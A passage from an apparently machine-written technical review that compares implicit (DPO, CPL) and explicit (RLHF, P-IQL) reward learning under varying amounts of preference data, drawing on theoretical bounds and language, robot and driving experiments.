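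No published study appears to vary the amount of pretraining a vision-language-action model receives and compare both kinds of reward at each level. One could train versions of OpenVLA on a tenth, a half and all of its robot episodes, then use each version to fit an implicit and an explicit reward to the same preference pairs. If a shortage of robot data limits implicit rewards, their ranking accuracy should rise steeply with the number of episodes. The accuracy of explicit rewards should change less, because much of what they need comes from images and text.

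## Can the amount of preference data explain the difference?

The amount of preference data explains only some of the difference between implicit and explicit rewards, and what the pairs compare can matter as much. An explicit reward model seems to learn more than an implicit one from a few thousand pairs, and explicit methods won most of the robot tests with 500 comparisons or fewer. But P-IQL also beat CPL when comparisons were plentiful, and in one set of language experiments, DPO barely improved when the number of pairs grew tenfold.

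### Limits that more data cannot remove

With unlimited preference pairs, RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy is too limited, and worse when only the reward model is. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the reward model's head and last block, online DPO beat RLHF.

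Fresh samples do not always make up for a limited policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO performs worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme that brings DPO's objective close to RLHF's.

They argue that having too little data acts like having too little capacity, because a network fitted to few preference pairs also approximates its target poorly. The effect of scarce data then depends on whether the reward or the policy is harder to learn.

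### Why a simple reward can need a complicated policy

A language model writes one token at a time, so its probability for an early token has to reflect what is likely to follow. Suppose that an answer consists of an opening and an ending, and that $\beta = 1$. A good ending earns a reward of 2, any other ending earns nothing, and the opening makes no difference to the reward. The reference policy, however, finds a good ending more often after some openings than after others. The best policy multiplies the probability of each opening by $e^{q^*/\beta}$ and rescales, where

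$$q^*(a)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|a)}\left[\exp\frac{r(a,b)}{\beta}\right]$$

is the value of opening $a$, averaged in this way over the endings $b$ that the reference policy might write.

| Opening | Chance of a good ending | Reward for the opening | Value $q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 1.91 |

A reward model only has to learn that the opening is irrelevant, while a DPO policy has to learn a different value for each opening. These differences reflect the reference policy's probabilities, not anyone's preferences.

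Shi and colleagues extend this to a result about sample size, using a similar two-token task. Each first token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect its reward, so the explicit reward model can be trained with a penalty that favours weights of zero. The policy's target also includes the values of the possible endings, which can depend on all $d$ features. The error is the average squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps over the training pairs. With $n$ pairs, and ignoring constants, the explicit model's error is at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the implicit reward's error is at least $d/n$. The table uses $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$.

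| Pairs | Explicit error, at most | Implicit error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 14,500 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The explicit model is guaranteed to do better only until the two bounds meet, at about $d^2/(k\log d)$ pairs. With 100,000 pairs, either reward could be more accurate. If the reward depended on all 1,000 features, the bounds would meet at about 145 pairs, so the guarantee relies heavily on the reward depending on few features. The guarantee is also weaker for the finished policies, whose performance bounds meet at about 2,400 pairs in this example, leaving out factors that depend on the data.

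The proof concerns one constructed task and fixes the weights for the second token at their correct values. Ordinary reward models don't use this penalty, although large networks may favour simple functions even without it. If a policy chose a whole answer in a single step, with probabilities of a matching form, both methods would need the same number of preference pairs.

The accompanying experiment is closer to real training. Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards from the same version of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for the better and the safer answer. Every model ranked at least 85% of its training pairs correctly. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward began to outperform the implicit one on both kinds of label. This supports the theory, but only for one small, rather old model.

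The argument may not apply to the original robot tests of CPL. Those tests used preference labels based on regret, so P-IQL's reward network had to learn the optimal advantage, which also depends on what happens later. That is a more complex target than an explicit reward model usually has. This could have helped CPL, but Cho and colleagues also used regret labels, and P-IQL outperformed CPL in their tests.

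### When the policy has more parameters than the reward

An earlier analysis, by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, counts parameters instead of relevant features. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the policy's probabilities depend on a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. Leaving out constants, the tuned policy falls short of the best possible reward by

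$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for RLHF,}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO,}$$

plus a further term in each case that comes from the KL penalty.

If the policy and the reward each have 1,000 parameters and $\beta = 0.1$, these expressions are equal at 100,000 pairs. With 10,000 pairs they are 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO, and with a million pairs they are 0.03 and 0.01. DPO therefore seems to need more data but to improve faster once it has enough. But if developers adjust $\beta$ to the sample size by setting it to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's error also becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the two methods differ only if the policy and the reward have different numbers of parameters.

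The two analyses differ here. Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters, because the reward is sparse and the policy's target is not. They also score a policy by the true reward minus the KL penalty, since both methods aim to maximize that quantity, whereas Nika and colleagues score it by the true reward alone. The two analyses largely agree about reward models that are too limited. Nika and colleagues find that RLHF then has an error that no amount of data can remove, while lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can reduce DPO's error.

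The bounds also extend to tasks with many steps, where the policy may need far more parameters than the reward. A reward for opening a drawer might depend on one number, the drawer's position, but the policy has to control every joint of the arm. This suggests that scarce preference data should favour explicit rewards more strongly in robotics than in language. But the extension assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that both trajectories start in the same state. It also uses its own version of DPO, which compares how often policies visit each state and action, so the bounds don't apply directly to CPL.

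### How many comparisons do researchers use?

Public preference sets for language usually contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses four: UltraFeedback with 61,000 pairs, Skywork with 77,000, RLHFlow with 100,000 and SHP with 385,000. Only SHP contains human choices, while automated systems labelled the others.

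Robot sets are much smaller unless a program supplies the labels. The table lists some of those used in the studies covered earlier.

| Robot data | Comparisons | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| CPL on MetaWorld, dense | 3.1 million per task | Computed regret |
| CPL on MetaWorld, sparse | 10,000 per task | Computed regret |
| Taranovic and colleagues, main tests | 50 or 500 per task | Best policy's log-probabilities |
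| Simulated walking robots | 100 or 500 per data set | People |
| FlowPRO | 90 to 161 per task | Operators' corrections |
| Serving toast, separate axes | 295 pairs of videos | People |
| Serving toast, one overall label | 1,492 pairs of videos | People |

The total number of comparisons can mislead because it doesn't show how often each item appears. UltraFeedback has one pair per prompt, consisting of the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers. In CPL's dense data, each of the 2,500 segments appears in 2,499 comparisons. The 3.1 million labels all follow from a single score for each segment, so together they give only a ranking of the 2,500 segments, which about 25,000 well-chosen comparisons could recover. The dense set therefore contains perhaps two or three times as much information about preferences as the sparse set, although it has about 300 times as many comparisons, and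 it covers only an eighth as many segments.

These dataset sizes partly fit the data-abundance hypothesis. CPL won its original tests with at least 10,000 comparisons, while explicit methods won with 500 in *Listwise Reward Estimation* and with 50 or 500 in the main tests of Taranovic and colleagues. But Cho and colleagues tested CPL with both dense and sparse comparisons, and it lost with both.

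### Do implicit rewards gain more from extra comparisons?

If implicit rewards need more data, they should gain more than explicit ones as the number of comparisons grows. Robot studies allow several tests of this. The table shows CPL's average success rate minus P-IQL's, in percentage points.

| Recordings | Dense comparisons | Sparse comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, state | +10.4 | +4.8 |
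| Original study, images | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Cho and colleagues, similar quality | −11.8 | −17.6 |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed quality | −18.2 | −17.4 |

CPL did better relative to P-IQL with dense comparisons than with sparse ones in three of the four cases. *Contrastive Preference Learning* suggests that CPL benefits more because denser comparisons provide more informative pairs of good and bad behaviour. But in all four cases, both methods had higher average success rates with the sparse data. On the original state data, CPL's lead grew with dense comparisons because its success rate fell only from 67.9% to 66.6%, while P-IQL's fell from 63.1% to 56.2%.

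The dense and sparse sets also contain different segments, so the earlier experiment that kept 5,000 segments fixed is a fairer test. In that experiment, extra comparisons usually helped CPL more than P-IQL. This is the best evidence that an implicit method gains more from extra comparisons, although P-IQL's untuned reward network may have caused much of the difference.

Increasing the total number of preferences gives a less consistent result. When Taranovic and colleagues raised the total from 50 to 500, CPL's average success rate rose by 24.7 points and P-IQL's by 21.8. But inverse preference learning, which like CPL has no separate reward network, gained only 14.1 points, so implicit methods as a group did not benefit more than explicit ones.

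A driving study seems to show that extra comparisons help DPO. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tuned a model that predicts the path a car should take over the next five seconds. The model builds each path from discrete action tokens, so it can compute the log-probabilities that DPO needs. It sampled 12 paths for each of 2,037 scenes, and the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro used camera images and an overhead view of each path to choose one. Pairing the chosen path with each of the other 11 gave about 22,400 pairs.

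For comparison, the researchers ran DPO on human preferences, with three pairs per scene. The table gives results on 479 other scenes. The rater score, from 0 to 10, depends on how closely a predicted path matches paths that people rated highly. The distance is between the predicted path and the one they liked best.

| Training | Rater score | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 7.29 | 3.11 |
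| DPO on machine-made pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the best human-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and DPO on human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation and DPO on machine-made pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rater score to the greater number and variety of machine-made pairs. The experiment can't confirm this, because the source of the labels changed along with their number. The machine-made pairs also compared the model's own samples, and training on a model's own output often helps for reasons other than the number or variety of pairs. The 11 pairs also provide less information than 11 independent comparisons would, since they all come from a single choice among 12 paths. Human pairs did better on the other measure, leading to paths closer to the one people liked best. The experiment did not include an explicit reward model for comparison.

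### Larger sets and better pairs in language

The language evidence comes closest to supporting the hypothesis when the training sets are small. The explicit reward's lead on familiar UltraFeedback pairs was much larger in the small-data tests of Razin and colleagues than in those of Lin and colleagues, though the models and settings also differed. The GPT-2 experiments of Shi and colleagues are better controlled and also show an advantage for the explicit reward when there are few training pairs.

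Qi and colleagues compared complete preference sets with subsets a tenth as large. They trained a 2-billion-parameter explicit reward model on each set and, separately, used each set to tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the DPO model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in per cent.

| Data | Reward model, full set | Random tenth | Selected tenth | DPO, full set | Random tenth | Selected tenth |
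|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.1 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 78.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 70.2 | 73.3 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.6 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Training on the full sets instead of a random tenth raised the explicit reward model's accuracy by 3.2 points on average but DPO's win rate by only 0.2 points. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The model's win rate was 2.6% before preference tuning, and even a tenth of these sets contains about 6,000 to 38,500 pairs, so DPO may already have had most of the data it could use with a tenth.

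Qi and colleagues use another DPO model to select the most difficult tenth of the pairs. They calculate its implicit reward for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one, then keep the pairs with the smallest difference. The DPO gradient gives such pairs more weight, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 3. The smallest differences are negative, so the selection starts with pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward. Some of these pairs may be labeled wrongly, but the selection still beat a random tenth in every row.

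The benefit of using selected pairs depends on what the reward model has to judge. According to Qi and colleagues, reward models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on the full set in over 67.5% of cases, but their detailed results show this in only 11 of 20 cases. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, models trained on the full set did better every time. For Skywork, accuracy on that section fell from 83.5% with the full set to 61.4% with the selected pairs and 63.4% with the random ones. A tenth of the data was nearly enough for chat, but it evidently left out much of what the reward model needed for mathematics and code.

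### When more labels do not help

A reward model can't learn preferences about behaviour that its data don't cover, however many labels it has. Suppose people care about a robot's speed and how tightly it grips an egg, but the two behaviours in each pair differ only in speed. Neither an explicit nor an implicit reward can learn the right grip from these pairs, whether there are 1,000 or 100,000.

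The bounds of Nika and colleagues include a factor for this,

$$\Lambda = \big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big\|,$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises how much the two items in a pair differ on each feature, on average, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A large $\Lambda$ means a large possible error. If every pair differs by 1 in speed and by 0 in grip, and $\lambda = 0.01$, then $\Lambda$ is 10. More pairs of the same kind leave it at 10. If one pair in ten differs by 1 in grip instead of speed, $\Lambda$ falls to about 3. Replacing a few comparisons can therefore help more than adding thousands.

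In the three-answer example of Gopalan and colleagues, B is the best answer, so more comparisons of A with C would only reinforce the policy's mistake. An explicit reward model does better in this example if the data contains at least a few comparisons with B.

It also matters whether comparisons connect items across pairs. In CPL's sparse data, 20,000 segments form 10,000 separate pairs. A model that gave every segment an independent score could fit all these pairs and still rank segments from different pairs at random. To connect the pairs, a model has to generalise from similar states and actions. The dense data directly connects all its segments but contains fewer of them, and both methods did better with the sparse data, which covers more segments.

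Poor coverage can also lead DPO to shift probability towards answers that nobody has judged. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) proves that when each answer appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while giving almost all its probability to answers outside the data. The loss reaches this minimum if the rejected answers have zero probability and the preferred ones have any probability above zero. Adding more pairs of this kind doesn't remove the problem.

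They also show where the probability can go, using a model that ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and people prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The sentences differ only in "cat" and "dog", so DPO raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". Once these scores reach 3 and −3, the probabilities are as follows.

| Answer | Before | After |
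|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| the dog sat | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| cat cat cat | 1.6% | 75% |

The policy ranks the training pair correctly but usually writes "cat cat cat". A real language model uses context, so it should not fail this badly. The example still shows why a low loss on the labelled pairs does not reliably predict what the policy will write.

### Making a few labels go further

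One remedy for scarce labels is to bring an explicit reward model back and use it to train the implicit reward. Fisch and colleagues call this *reward-model distillation*. They fit an explicit reward to the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its differences. If $\Delta r$ is the gap between the explicit rewards of two answers, and $\Delta\hat r_\theta$ is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the same answers, training minimises

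$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r_\theta)^2\big].$$

If the explicit model is 90% confident that the first answer is better, its rewards differ by about 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's two log-ratios should differ by about 22. A larger difference increases this loss, whereas it would keep reducing the DPO loss. The pairs don't need human labels, so the policy can train on as many new pairs as the explicit model can score. If the reward is perfect and the pairs cover every possible answer, this training gives the same optimal policy as RLHF, but without reinforcement learning.

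Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts, using sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time. In the full data, among pairs where one summary was at least 10% longer, the longer one won 61% of the time. A separate reward model, trained on the original human preferences, was used to label the pairs and evaluate the final policies.

Distillation beat DPO and IPO when longer summaries won no more than half the time. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. When shorter summaries usually won, training five reward models on subsets with different length biases worked better. The policy was then trained to match whichever of the five was closest to its own implicit reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

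DPO and the distilled policies learned from the same 30,000 labels, so the explicit reward model helped without extra human judgements. But because every training set was the same size, the experiment is better evidence that distillation works with biased labels than that it works with few labels.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* addresses scarcity more directly. In its tests on walking robots, the classifier described earlier learned from 100 or 500 human judgements and then labelled many more pairs. A classifier trained on 100 judgements could label almost 500,000 pairs by comparing 1,000 segments with each other.

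These labels contain no new information about what people want, and they repeat the classifier's mistakes. They do add coverage, because CPL can learn from segments that no person compared. CPL's mixed results on the walking robots therefore depend partly on how well an explicit model generalised from the human judgements, so they can't show that an implicit reward works with 100 labels without an explicit model.
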